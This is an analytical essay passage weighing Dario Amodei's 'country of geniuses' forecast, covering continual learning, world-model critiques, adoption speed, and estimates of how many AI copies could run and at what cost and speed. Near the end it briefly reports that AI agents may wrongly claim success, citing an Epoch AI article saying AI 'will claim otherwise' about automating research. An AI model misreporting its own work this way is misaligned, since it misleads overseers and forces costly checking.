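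That answer comes from Patel's *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview in which Patel pressed him on memory. Amodei grants that it is puzzling how much text models need, since people never see trillions of words. But unlike a brain, a network starts as random numbers, so he places training somewhere between evolution and an individual's education. He places what a copy then learns inside its context window between a person's short-term and long-term learning. A million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. He thinks that broad training and learning in context "may just be enough" to produce the country of geniuses. He isn't sure, but even if they fall short, he expects them to supply a large part of it and to generate trillions of dollars in revenue.

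Amodei's best evidence is programming. He said that some Anthropic engineers no longer write any code, and that unfamiliarity with the company's code is not one of the main complaints about Claude. Patel objected that programming is a special case, because the code serves as a written memory that few other jobs have. Amodei answered that Patel was conceding the point. If a new engineer needs six months to learn the code and a model can simply read it, he argued, the model has done its on-the-job learning in the context window.

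Both are right about programming, but it is unclear how much other work resembles it. A tax accountant's files contain most of what a successor needs, while a video editor's sense of what Patel finds funny may not be written down anywhere. Amodei replies that an AI editor could study every past episode, the record of earlier edits and the audience's comments, and then ask the staff about the rest. The two also disagree about what happens when the record grows very long. Patel pointed out that context windows grew from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but had stayed near that length since, and that users say models get worse at the longest lengths. Amodei considers this an engineering problem, because models do badly at lengths they haven't trained on and serving long contexts requires storing a very large cache.

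The cache can take up a lot of memory. At Llama 3's 320 kilobytes per token, a million tokens of context need 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model's weights. A hundred million tokens, Patel's upper figure for six months of experience, would need 32 terabytes. Newer designs store much less per token, so these figures are too high for current models. But longer histories still mean fewer copies per chip, so the reply supports the first assumption but somewhat weakens the second, that copies are cheap.

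Amodei also saw a good chance that his company or another would solve continual learning itself within a year or two. Patel had meanwhile become somewhat more definite that it would arrive slowly. In a December piece for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he compared it to in-context learning, which GPT-3 made famous in 2020 but which still has plenty of room for improvement. He expected some company to release a partial version in 2026 and thought reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years, so he no longer expected the first company to make progress to dominate the market. This forecast was milder than the "huge discontinuity" he described in his June essay, though he had expected a broken early version first even then.

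Some readers think continual learning is overrated as a subject. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), a commentary on LessWrong, calls Patel "remarkably obsessed with continual learning". An earlier commentary, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, makes the more useful objection that once its author works out how to get an AI to do a task, that task is done. Every copy can use a good set of instructions without further training, whereas a firm that trains one clerk still has to train the next. This objection is strong for routine tasks but weaker for the work of Patel's editors, which changes with every episode.

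### Two complaints about world models

A worker with a perfect memory would still be dangerous to employ if it couldn't foresee the effects of its actions. To foresee them, it needs a *world model*, an internal representation of how a situation works. The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus both argue that language models lack a proper one. People often quote them together, but they mean rather different things by the term.

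LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, set out his position in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He describes an agent that plans in a cycle:

1. It estimates the present state of its surroundings.
2. It proposes a sequence of actions.
3. Its world model predicts the states that those actions would lead to.
4. It scores the predicted states against its goals.
5. It searches for a better sequence, carries out the first step of the best one, and begins again.

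The predictions in the third step have to be abstract. A driver needs to predict whether the car ahead will stop, not how each leaf on the roadside trees will move. LeCun argues that a network trained to predict the next word learns what people tend to write about the world, which is a sparse and incomplete record. When it answers, it produces a likely continuation without first comparing the consequences of different actions. In talks, he estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that, at two megabytes a second, the eyes have sent the brain around 10^14 bytes, as much as all the text that trains a large language model. A person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read that text. On this view, language models lack the right kind of data, mostly video and physical interaction.

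LeCun has also argued that mistakes accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of sending the answer off course, and nothing brings it back, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability

(1 − e)^n

If a model makes one error per thousand tokens and never recovers from an error, a 1,000-token answer has about a 37 percent chance of being correct, and a 10,000-token answer has almost no chance. The arithmetic is sound, but the assumption that models never recover no longer describes these systems well. In 2025, Patel was already impressed by models that noticed an unproductive line of thought and corrected themselves. Agents can also find errors by running tests.

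Sutskever gave the proponents' more general reply in a 2023 interview with Patel, arguing that to predict the next word really well, a model has to understand whatever produced the words. In a talk with Nvidia's chief executive the same year, he gave the example of a detective novel whose last page reveals the culprit's name. A model that predicts the name correctly must have followed the plot. Other proponents point to small cases in which a text predictor has evidently learned a procedure. Amodei recalls giving an early model a list of house prices and floor areas and watching it complete the pattern, which amounts to fitting a line through the points. Karpathy mentions research on networks that do this, which found signs that they internally run something like the standard method for reducing error step by step. He concludes that learning to predict text fills a model with knowledge and,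 separately, builds small algorithms for solving problems.

The detective novel example is weaker evidence than it seems, because no language model predicts text perfectly. Perfect prediction might require a complete model of the story, but imperfect prediction could come from good models of common situations and rough guesses about rare ones. Much text is also predictable from habit and cliché.

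Marcus objects to that patchwork. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* (2025), he argues that a capable system needs explicit representations of the things it deals with, which it can keep stable, inspect and update as events change. Ordinary software has these. A bank's database, for example, holds one balance for each account and updates it after a withdrawal. A language model may recite the rules of chess and still make an illegal move halfway through a game, because it doesn't reliably keep track of the board. Developers can train away a particular error, but Marcus expects similar ones to appear in places nobody can predict.

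LeCun would change what a network learns from and what it predicts. He still wants a neural network to learn its world model by itself, and at the end of 2025 he left Meta to start a company that builds such models. Marcus has argued for decades that such learning needs to work alongside explicit symbols and rules. Better video data would address much of LeCun's objection but little of Marcus's. An agent that keeps its facts in a database and checks its moves with a chess program would partly address Marcus's objection, but not LeCun's concern about the lack of physical experience.

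LeCun and Marcus both deny that each copy is an expert, but their objections have different consequences for a large population of copies. If LeCun is right, the copies might still do well at text-based work but be weak at planning in unfamiliar physical settings. The errors Marcus describes would appear in every kind of work, including accounts and computer code. Sutskever gives a common example in which a user asks a model to fix a bug and the model introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first. Sutskever blames narrow training and poor generalisation, while Marcus would blame the missing representation, and the example fits either explanation.

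Sutskever also partly defends the models against LeCun's observation that teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to prepare people for seeing and moving, so comparing them with a machine that starts from nothing is unfair. But he doesn't think this defence extends to mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. People learn those quickly too, so he concludes that people probably have better learning methods than the models do.

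### A country of good students

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, thinks the copies could fall well short of a country of geniuses even if they remembered everything and made no silly mistakes. In *The Einstein AI Model* (2025), he says he went from being an excellent student to a mediocre researcher because he was good at answering questions but had few ideas that his teachers hadn't already given him. He argues that great discoveries come from people who ask a question that others haven't thought of, or who doubt something that everyone else in the field believes, and that Einstein was not simply a better version of the student with top marks.

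Developers, by contrast, train models to give answers that people already accept, and test them on hard problems with known solutions. Wolf thinks this produces very obedient students, and that a datacenter full of them would be a country of "yes-men on servers". This challenges the first assumption, because Wolf's students know as much as Amodei's experts but lack the trait that makes experts important. It also challenges the last assumption, because a million copies that accept the same mistaken premise will each work out its consequences.

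CRISPR, Amodei's example of a discovery that could have come earlier, fits Wolf's argument at least as well. Having more people who knew the basic facts might not have helped much if none of them wondered whether a bacterial defence could edit genes. Amodei nearly conceded this in the February interview. He is almost certain that AI will master tasks with checkable answers, and his one remaining fundamental doubt is about tasks without them, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a discovery like CRISPR. But he says that skills learned on checkable problems already carry over substantially to the others.

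A defender of the forecasts could also accept Wolf's description and say that good students are worth having. Most research, and nearly all engineering and administration, consists of working through questions that somebody has already asked. The country would then be very productive but would depend on outsiders for its best questions. Wolf's case is also based on how developers trained models in early 2025, and it might not hold for models trained differently.

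Another worry about running many copies is that they will all think alike. Patel asked Sutskever how much a million copies of him would speed up AI research. Sutskever expected diminishing returns and wasn't sure that literal copies would add much, because a research group needs people who think differently. Patel added that even models from rival companies are strikingly similar. Sutskever attributed this to the first and longest stage of training, for which every company uses much the same text. Later stages introduce some variety. He also suggested letting agents see each other's work on the same problem and giving them a reason to differ, so that if one takes the obvious approach, others may try something else.

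The collapse Karpathy describes in model outputs makes the same difficulty worse, since even repeated attempts by a single model explore only a narrow range of ideas. He thinks developers could probably make outputs more varied, but only up to a point, because a model pushed too far starts using rare words and drifts into a language of its own. Companies also have little incentive to try, as most customers want the right answer and don't care whether it is original.

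Karpathy had a further reason to doubt the fourth assumption, that copies coordinate. In October 2025 he saw no real culture or organisation among language models. No model was writing books for other models to read and build on, and he thought models were still too childlike to do so, despite their knowledge. Some of this is already out of date. The agents that built Carlini's compiler left notes for their successors, and the swarm that attacked Hugging Face was organised enough to alarm Amodei. But neither amounts to a body of knowledge that grows from one project to the next, which is what Karpathy had in mind.

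### Waiting for the world

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates three things that forecasts often treat as one: progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations. Better models speed up progress in methods, but adoption depends on how fast institutions can change, which they expect to take decades. This argument would hold even if all the copies were original. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electric power in factories. Owners who merely replaced the steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came about forty years later, after owners had rebuilt the factories and reorganised the work around many small motors. Adoption is slower still in medicine and other risky fields, because mistakes can cause serious harm and regulators want evidence.

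Narayanan and Kapoor also question how much intelligence helps with some problems. They doubt, for example, that AI will greatly outperform trained people at predicting political events, because chance limits how well anyone can do. Mostly, though, they deny that output grows with the number of copies, since extra copies can't shorten a clinical trial or make a hospital trust a new tool.

Amodei agrees with a version of this. He told Patel that when a large company buys Claude Code, lawyers review the contract, security staff check the product, and executives have to explain the spending to managers two levels down who are responsible for 3,000 developers. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology "but not infinitely fast", and cites Anthropic's revenue as a sign of the pace. Revenue rose from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion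 and $10 billion in 2025. He thinks that once the country of geniuses exists, trillions in revenue might take another year or two to arrive, or conceivably five. He limits what Anthropic spends on computing because of this possible delay. A company that bought a trillion dollars' worth of computing a year, expecting tenfold growth, would go bankrupt if the growth came a year late.

Patel rejects the adoption argument. He told Amodei that "diffusion is cope", an excuse for what models can't yet do. Companies already hire people constantly, despite the trouble involved, and pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages worldwide. An AI worker should be easier to absorb, he argues, because it can read a company's messages and files in minutes, and an employer who has vetted one copy has vetted them all. In his conversation with Karpathy, he gave the example of an experienced immigrant, who finds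 a job or starts a business without waiting for the economy to make a place for him. In his view, AI workers would do the same if they were as good as people.

This is a fair challenge to anyone who blames slow adoption for the modest effects of present systems. It is less effective against Narayanan and Kapoor's longer-term claim, because immigrants also have to wait for building permits and test results, and they would wait longer if ten million of them arrived in one year.

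Karpathy doubts that AI will speed up economic growth. He has looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones in the growth figures and can't find it, because each spread so gradually that growth stayed near 2 percent a year. He expects AI to follow the same pattern, and says that people who talk of geniuses in data centers are assuming a sudden jump with no precedent. Patel answers that the Industrial Revolution was such a jump, since it raised growth from about 0.2 percent to 2 percent without any single magical invention, and that AI would add labour itself, as billions of capable workers. Karpathy isn't persuaded, but says he is willing to be convinced.

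Karpathy's scepticism comes largely from five years of work on self-driving cars, and it leads to the last objection, that dependable skill needs long experience of real problems. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself in 1986, and around 2014 Karpathy took a faultless ride through Palo Alto in one of the cars that became Waymo's. Yet in 2025 he still considered the problem unsolved at scale. He describes progress as a "march of nines". Getting a system to work 90 percent of the time is the first nine, 99 percent is the second, and each further nine takes as much work as the one before. His team at Tesla got through two or three in his five years there. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about self-driving, that developers could make the cars safer only by gradually putting them on the road and recording what happened.

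Patel thinks the comparison may be too gloomy. Much of the time spent on self-driving cars went into basic perception and common sense, which language models already supply, so moving them into a new profession might be more like taking a finished car to a new city. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this the models really supply. He also thinks software needs to be as reliable as driving, because one bad error can expose the personal data of millions of people. Copies make that requirement stricter. If an engineer causes one disaster in seven years, a million equally careful copies will cause nearly 400 a day. A million human engineers would cause just as many, but their mistakes would differ, so colleagues with other habits would have some chance of catching them.

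Having many copies does help with gaining experience, as Patel's idea of pooled learning implies. A million copies could see more tax returns in a week than an accountant sees in a career, and if they could combine the lessons, their judgement should improve very quickly. The gain is smaller when feedback is slow. Someone who starts a company, one of Patel's own examples of learning from life, may need ten years to find out whether it was a good idea, and a million copies that each started one on the same day would have to wait just as long.

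## How many copies could run, and at what cost

Most of the critics' arguments would apply to a thousand copies as well as to a million, so they don't establish how many copies anyone could run. Forecasters' estimates range from about 100,000 to almost two billion, partly because of real uncertainty and partly because they count different things. Some count copies running at one moment, while others count worker equivalents. They also differ in whether they start from the computers used for one training run, those of one company, or those of the whole world.

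### Reusing the training computers

Amodei bases his estimate of "millions of copies" on the computers that trained the model. The calculation uses two rules of thumb. Training a model with N weights on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, and producing one token with the finished model takes about 2 × N. Training takes three times as much work per token because the computers first predict the token and then work backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each weight, and this second step takes about twice as much work as the prediction.

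If training lasted T seconds, the machines performed 6ND / T operations a second. A copy that writes r tokens a second uses 2N × r. Dividing the first by the second gives

copies = (6ND / T) / (2N × r) = 3D / (T × r)

The number of copies doesn't depend on the model's size, because a bigger model needs more computing for each copy but also needed proportionally more machines to train. Take a model trained for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) on 15 trillion tokens, with copies that write 10 tokens a second. The formula gives about 580,000 copies. At 33 tokens a second, the writing speed implied by Amodei's footnote, it gives 175,000. To run a million copies at that speed, the developer would need to have trained on about 86 trillion tokens in the same 90 days. Practice tasks raise the number of copies. A developer that spends as much computing on them as on text, within the same 90 days,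 needs twice as many machines, which can then run twice as many copies.

The formula also assumes that chips reach the same fraction of their theoretical speed in training and in use, but they are slower in use. In training, the whole text is available in advance, so the chips can process many tokens at once. In use, the model must generate each token before it can start the next, and batching makes up for this only until the caches fill the memory. In *Compute Forecast*, the AI 2027 scenario's supplement on computing power, Romeo Dean (2025) assumes that chips reach 40 percent of their theoretical speed in training but 10 percent when serving OpenAI's customers in 2024. Those figures reduce the estimate from 580,000 copies to 145,000.

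Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* calls it "irregular" to assume that a developer pursuing self-improving AI would run millions of copies on the training cluster. The developer would presumably want many of those machines for experiments and for training the next model. But it could also rent more, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. The training cluster is a convenient starting point for an estimate, though the actual number of copies could be lower or higher.

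### Counting tokens

In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, tried to count worker equivalents more directly. It estimated how many tokens OpenAI's models produce in a day, then divided by the number a person processes in a working day.

The institute estimated OpenAI's daily token output in two ways. It first used press reports to estimate that OpenAI runs its models on the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Allowing for low utilisation, that is about 10^25 operations a day. The institute guessed that GPT-5 uses between 50 and 300 billion weights for each token, so by the 2N rule a token takes 100 to 600 billion operations, and OpenAI could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The second estimate was based on ChatGPT's usage of about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus another quarter for software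 that calls the model directly, the total is 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

Two ways of converting tokens into workers then gave very different answers:

1. *Thinking speed.* People think at around 380 words a minute, which over eight hours comes to roughly 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.
2. *Finished tasks.* METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, times skilled people on software tasks and then sets models to do the same ones. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. Dividing by these gives between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

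Converting by thinking speed treats a token from GPT-5 as equal to a token of human thought. If a person thinks at a rate of about 30,000 tokens an hour, GPT-5 used between 3 and 33 times as many tokens as a person would to reach the same result on METR's tasks. Converting by finished tasks is closer to what "worker equivalent" should mean, because it measures what the tokens accomplish, but it depends on one kind of work. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a human translator would think, so it kept both conversions and arrived at a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

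The 7 million figure refers to workers on eight-hour days, not copies running at once. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is about 220 million a second, which would take some 4.4 million copies running day and night at 50 tokens a second each.

Repeating this exercise with more recent traffic requires separating new tokens from resent ones. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, agents were using 7.3 trillion tokens as of August 2026, on a seven-day average, against 1.4 trillion for people. More than 85 percent of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts, the history that an agent's loop keeps resending. If only 15 percent of the tokens are new, counting all of them as thought would overstate the workforce nearly sevenfold.

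### Comparing computers with brains

For comparison, Epoch AI also applies an older method to the same OpenAI hardware, dividing the available computing power by that of a human brain. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, or about 8.6 × 10^19 a day, the hardware's 10^25 operations a day would match roughly 116,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000.

Its post says this is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million divided by 100,000 is 70. A ratio of 500 would fit a workforce of about 50 million. The gap is even smaller than 70 because the brain comparison assumes brains that run day and night, while the 7 million work eight hours a day. Running 116,000 brains around the clock would provide about 350,000 eight-hour working days every 24 hours, which reduces the gap to a factor of 20.

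The remaining gap is little help in estimating how many copies OpenAI can run. By Epoch AI's own figures, GPT-5 writing 10 tokens a second uses between 1 and 6 trillion operations a second, hundreds of times fewer than the 10^15 assumed for the brain. The brain may do far more computation for each word than a language model does, or the 10^15 figure may be wrong, since estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain. Either way, the number of copies that fit on a rack depends on what the model needs, so the brain comparison was more useful before there were models to measure.

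### Counting by chip memory

The number of current agents that can run is often limited by the memory that holds their caches, so Li and Bye (2026) start from memory in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, a summary of a longer Epoch AI report of 2 October 2026. They take projected shipments from 2025 through 2027 of high-bandwidth memory, the fast and expensive kind that AI chips use. They then calculate how many Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalents, manufacturers could build with it, and multiply by the number of agents that one chip can run at once.

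Li and Bye estimate that 33 to 171 million agents could run at the same time using today's most capable models. Each agent can work 168 hours a week, about 4.2 times a full-time employee's 40, so together they could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The same hardware could run 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper and more efficient model, and they could work as many hours as 8 billion employees.

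Memory is a sensible limit to assume because the AI industry can't get much more of it by outbidding other customers. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips took over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, by value, and as much of the specialised packaging that joins memory to processor. Processor manufacturing has more slack. Dean expected AI chips to need no more than about 40 percent of the most advanced production lines by 2027, even if their output doubled every year.

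The number of agents per chip is less certain, because it depends on how much text each agent keeps in its context. NVIDIA describes a benchmark, AA-AgentPerf, that replays recorded coding sessions with pauses for tool calls and counts how many agents a system can serve before any of them falls below a minimum speed. The requests in those sessions average about 27,000 tokens. Epoch AI's index of chip performance assumes nearly ten times as many, with 262,000 tokens already in the cache, and the same chip could hold far fewer agents at that length. An agent three days into a project will be closer to Epoch AI's assumption than to the benchmark's average.

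Calculated capacity can also exceed what a real service achieves. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the index, says that Epoch AI checked the index by running the model Kimi K3 on a GB300 and measured about half the calculated throughput. A similar shortfall would reduce the October report's estimate to between 16 and 85 million frontier agents.

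Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's AI computing power has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Capacity for running agents has recently grown even faster. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that all the AI chips sold by mid-2026 had 4.6 times the capacity for running agents of those sold by mid-2025, but only 2.6 times the peak arithmetic speed. Capacity grew more than arithmetic speed because newer chips also have more and faster memory and pass data to one another more quickly. Epoch AI doesn't expect this rate to last. On its index, a GB300 counts as eight of Nvidia's older H200s, but a next-generation chip will count as only about 2.2 GB300s.

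### AI 2027's copies

For any of these counts, the owner can choose between running many slow copies and running fewer fast ones. Dean's forecast for AI 2027 illustrates the tradeoff with a hypothetical 2027 inference chip that has the silicon area of sixty H100s, 17.8 terabytes of memory and a price of $600,000. A model with 10 trillion weights takes up 5 terabytes. After a reserve for other purposes, 11 terabytes remain for caches, enough for 440 copies with 20,000 tokens of history each. To produce the next token for every copy, the chip has to read all 16 terabytes of weights and caches. It can read 720 terabytes a second, so each copy gets 45 tokens a second. This calculation uses the formula for time per step from the start of the report.

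A thousand such chips could run 440,000 copies in this way. The owner could instead spread each set of weights over ten chips and serve only ten copies from it. The thousand chips would then run 1,000 copies, each at 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy would be thirty times faster, but total output would fall from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. The hardware would cost about $1,400 per slow copy and $600,000 per fast copy.

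Dean expects the leading company to choose something in between and to use 6 percent of its computing power to run AI researchers. That would run 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second each in early 2027, and 600,000 at 430 by the end of the year. The forecast's summary gives different year-end figures, with about a million copies running at a higher speed. Dean keeps the share at 6 percent because the AI researchers also need computing power for their experiments, which take 35 percent by the end of the year.

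The numbers for late 2027, including the 600,000, depend on the assumption that AI will greatly speed up research. In the scenario, AI researchers have by then found methods so efficient that a far more capable model needs only 2 trillion weights, which allows more and faster copies. The figure for early 2027 depends less on this assumption, though it still requires the special chip. Dean projected that the world's total computing power would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, which seems conservative compared with Emberson's 3.3.

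| Way of counting | Computers counted | Result | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hardware | One 90-day run on 15 trillion tokens | 145,000 to 580,000 | Copies writing 10 tokens a second |
| Tokens (Epoch AI) | OpenAI's in late 2025 | 7 million | People working eight-hour days |
| Brain computing power (Epoch AI) | OpenAI's in late 2025 | 100,000 | Brains running day and night |
| Chip memory (Li and Bye) | The world's, from memory shipped 2025 to 2027 | 33 to 171 million | Frontier agents running at once |
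| AI 2027 (Dean) | 6 percent of one company's in 2027 | 300,000 to 600,000 | Fast copies doing AI research |

The forecasts in the last two rows roughly agree, although their numbers look far apart. Dean estimates that the leading company will have 15 to 20 percent of the world's computing power by the end of 2027. The same share of Li and Bye's agents would be 5 to 34 million, and 6 percent of those would be between 300,000 and 2 million. Some of this agreement must be luck, since the two forecasts assume different models, chips and speeds.

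Amodei's "millions of copies" for a single developer therefore looks reasonable for 2027, provided the developer uses most of its machines to run them. His figure of 50 million copies is within the range for the whole world but above the range for any one company, unless the model runs as efficiently as DeepSeek's.

### What a copy costs

Running a copy is already cheap compared with professional wages. In a 2025 post, Epoch AI put the price of GPT-5's output at $10 per million tokens, so an hour-long METR task that used 100,000 to 1 million tokens cost $1 to $10. A software engineer might earn $50 to $100 an hour.

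The price of a given ability is also falling fast. *The plunging price of thought*, an Epoch AI report of September 2026 by Emberson and Roodman, measures the cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Epoch AI puts the fall at about 47 percent every quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. Electricity, computing and DNA sequencing never became cheaper that quickly. If the same rate applied to a task that costs $10 today, it would cost 77 cents in a year and about 6 cents in two.

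Not all of the fall in prices lets an owner run more copies on the same chips, because prices also fall when competitors cut their margins or hardware gets cheaper. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year, and estimated that better algorithms accounted for about a threefold fall. At that rate, chips that run 100,000 copies of a model today could run about 300,000 equally capable copies a year from now. Better chips, and more of them, would increase the number further.

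The philosopher Toby Ord points to an opposite trend, in which agents cost more and more to run as they take on longer tasks. Both trends can be real, because the falling price is for work that models could already do, while Ord is concerned with the hardest work that any model can do. In an invented example, this year's best agent does a day's work for $200, or $25 for each hour a person would need. A year later, a small new model does the same work for about $15, and the newest large model can do a job that takes a person two weeks, at the same price per token as the old one. That job is ten times as long, so if it needs ten times as many tokens, it costs $2,000, which is still $25 an hour. But without caching, resending the history makes the total text grow with the square of the job's length, and the job costs $20,000, or $250 an hour. Caching brings the cost down towards the lower figure,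 though the cached text still takes up memory that other copies could use.

The price of matching earlier models' best work falls sharply, while the price of the best current work may rise. A country of geniuses would by definition need the best models at first and would have to keep each copy on a task for weeks, so it might well be small and expensive in its first year. But if prices kept falling thirteenfold a year, a budget that paid for 100,000 geniuses in that year would pay for 1.3 million equally good ones in the next. That assumption is very uncertain, because the five benchmarks measure performance on problems and games, and the price of jobs that last for weeks might not fall as fast.

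Li and Bye's revenue figures give another idea of current costs. They calculate that annual revenue would be $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion if only 20 percent of the hardware served paying customers at present prices. If the lower revenue goes with the lower number of agents and the higher revenue with the higher number, each agent would bring in about $45 per hour of running in the first case and $18 in the second. Both figures are much higher than the $1.80 that GPT-5 would have cost for an hour of writing at 50 tokens a second. The charge for rereading old text and the higher prices of the top models probably explain some of the difference. An hour of running may accomplish far more or far less than an hour of human work, so these figures don't compare directly with wages.

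Developers may not find enough customers for so many agents at those prices. Li and Bye expect developers' revenue to reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it keeps growing fivefold a year, well short of what the hardware could earn. Either prices would have to fall or some agents would go unused. Lower prices would benefit people who want to run many copies more than the companies that pay for the chips.

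### Whether a copy can do the job

Every estimate of worker equivalents in this section is qualified. Epoch AI's figure of 7 million applies only to tasks that AI could already do, and Epoch AI said that OpenAI could not fill the jobs of 7 million people. Li and Bye compare hours and do not settle whether the work is of equal quality. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a blog post from March 2026, sets a more demanding standard. It reserves the term "digital employee" for an agent that takes a rough request, such as a report on competitors, and works on it for full days until it is done, solving problems or seeking help along the way.

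In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work and judged the results by the standard it applies to employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of the six met that standard, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. They included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the institute's capabilities index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

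This is one employer with its own standard of good work, and a model that falls short of it can still save staff a lot of time. But the setting should have suited the models, because Epoch AI's staff know how to use AI and mostly research, calculate and write at a computer, much like the remote worker in Amodei's definition. Even the models with the best benchmark scores failed, so a high score on problems with known answers is evidently not enough to make a model a good employee. In October Epoch AI had also published an article in which Owen and Bye asked whether AI can automate AI research yet and answered "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

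If an agent may wrongly report success, somebody has to check its work, and the checker's time adds to the cost of each copy. Suppose a person needs ten minutes to check work that would have taken a colleague an hour. Checking the work of the 7 million worker equivalents at OpenAI would take well over a million people. At $60 an hour, each check would add $10 to a task that cost between $1 and $10 to run. Halving the price of tokens would save at most $5 per task, whereas an agent whose work didn't need checking would save $10.

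## How much faster than people the copies would work

A cheap agent may still take longer over a task than a person. Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times human speed is for reading and writing text, not for finishing tasks. *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through a computer's screen, treats the two as separate measurements: the average time per token after the first, and end-to-end latency, which is the time from the start of a task to success or failure.

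### What limits the speed of text

Epoch AI estimates human thought at 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or 8.3 tokens a second. A copy that writes 100 tokens a second therefore produces text about 12 times as fast as a person thinks.

Because each token depends on the ones before it, extra chips make a copy faster only if they share the work on a single token. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculates how far this can go. In simplified form,

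time per token = time to exchange results + the longer of (time to read the weights, time to compute)

Splitting a model across more chips leaves each chip fewer weights to read, but the chips take longer to exchange results. A model processes text in a series of layers, and the chips typically exchange results four times in each layer. Erdil puts the fixed delay of one exchange at 6.8 microseconds on Nvidia's H100 chips. In a model with 100 layers, these delays alone would add up to about 2.7 milliseconds per token, so it couldn't exceed about 370 tokens a second however fast its memory was. The figure of 1,350 tokens a second in the previous section counted only the time taken to read memory, so a real system would be slower.

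Better chips speed up each copy less than one might expect. Erdil calculates that doubling memory speed shortens the time per token by 20 percent or less when the text so far is short. The chip company Groq keeps weights in memory that is up to 24 times as fast as an H100's, yet in 2024 its service was generally only two to three times faster than the fastest service on Nvidia chips. Erdil also calculates that a model with 70 billion weights could generate at most 105 tokens a second on Nvidia's V100, 132 on the next generation and 152 on the H100. The number of copies that the world's chips can run has grown much faster than the speed of each copy.

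Larger models are also slower. Erdil's rule of thumb is that speed falls with the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large runs half as fast. If the first genius-level models were unusually large, they would be slow by the standards of their time. By the same rule, a later model that did the same work with a quarter of the weights would run twice as fast.

*Speculative decoding* partly avoids the limit of generating one token at a time. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The system keeps the draft up to the first rejected token, replaces that token and starts again. If the large model accepts each drafted token with a probability of 80 percent, a draft of five yields about 3.4 tokens per pass on average. The procedure leaves the large model's probabilities for each token unchanged, so quality doesn't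 drop. In Erdil's calculations, it doubles the speed of a 405-billion-weight model, from 35 to 71 tokens a second, for a slightly higher price per token.

### What a faster copy costs

An owner can also make each copy faster by serving fewer at once. The chips then have less data to send to each other, but each copy costs more to run because fewer customers share the cost of reading the model's weights. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a measurement on older Nvidia chips in which the cost fell by a factor of 2.6 when the number of requests served together rose from 8 to 48.

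Long conversation histories make speed more expensive. Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, whose weights take up 244 gigabytes. With 100,000 tokens of history, each conversation has a 36-gigabyte cache, so in a batch of more than about seven conversations, the caches take longer to read than the weights. Reading the cache alone would cost about $6 per million tokens. Erdil expects DeepSeek-V3, which has a much smaller cache, to cost about a sixth as much in this situation.

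Anthropic now sells a fast mode that runs the same model up to 2.5 times faster, at $40 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and $80 for Fable 5.2. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*, fast mode at first cost up to six times the standard rate for Opus 4.6, or $150 per million output tokens for most requests. By June 2026, Anthropic was charging $50 per million for fast output from Opus 4.8.

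The company recommends fast mode for live debugging and urgent work, and standard speed for long tasks that agents do alone. Amodei's geniuses would mostly do these long tasks, and today's customers have little reason to pay extra for speed on them.

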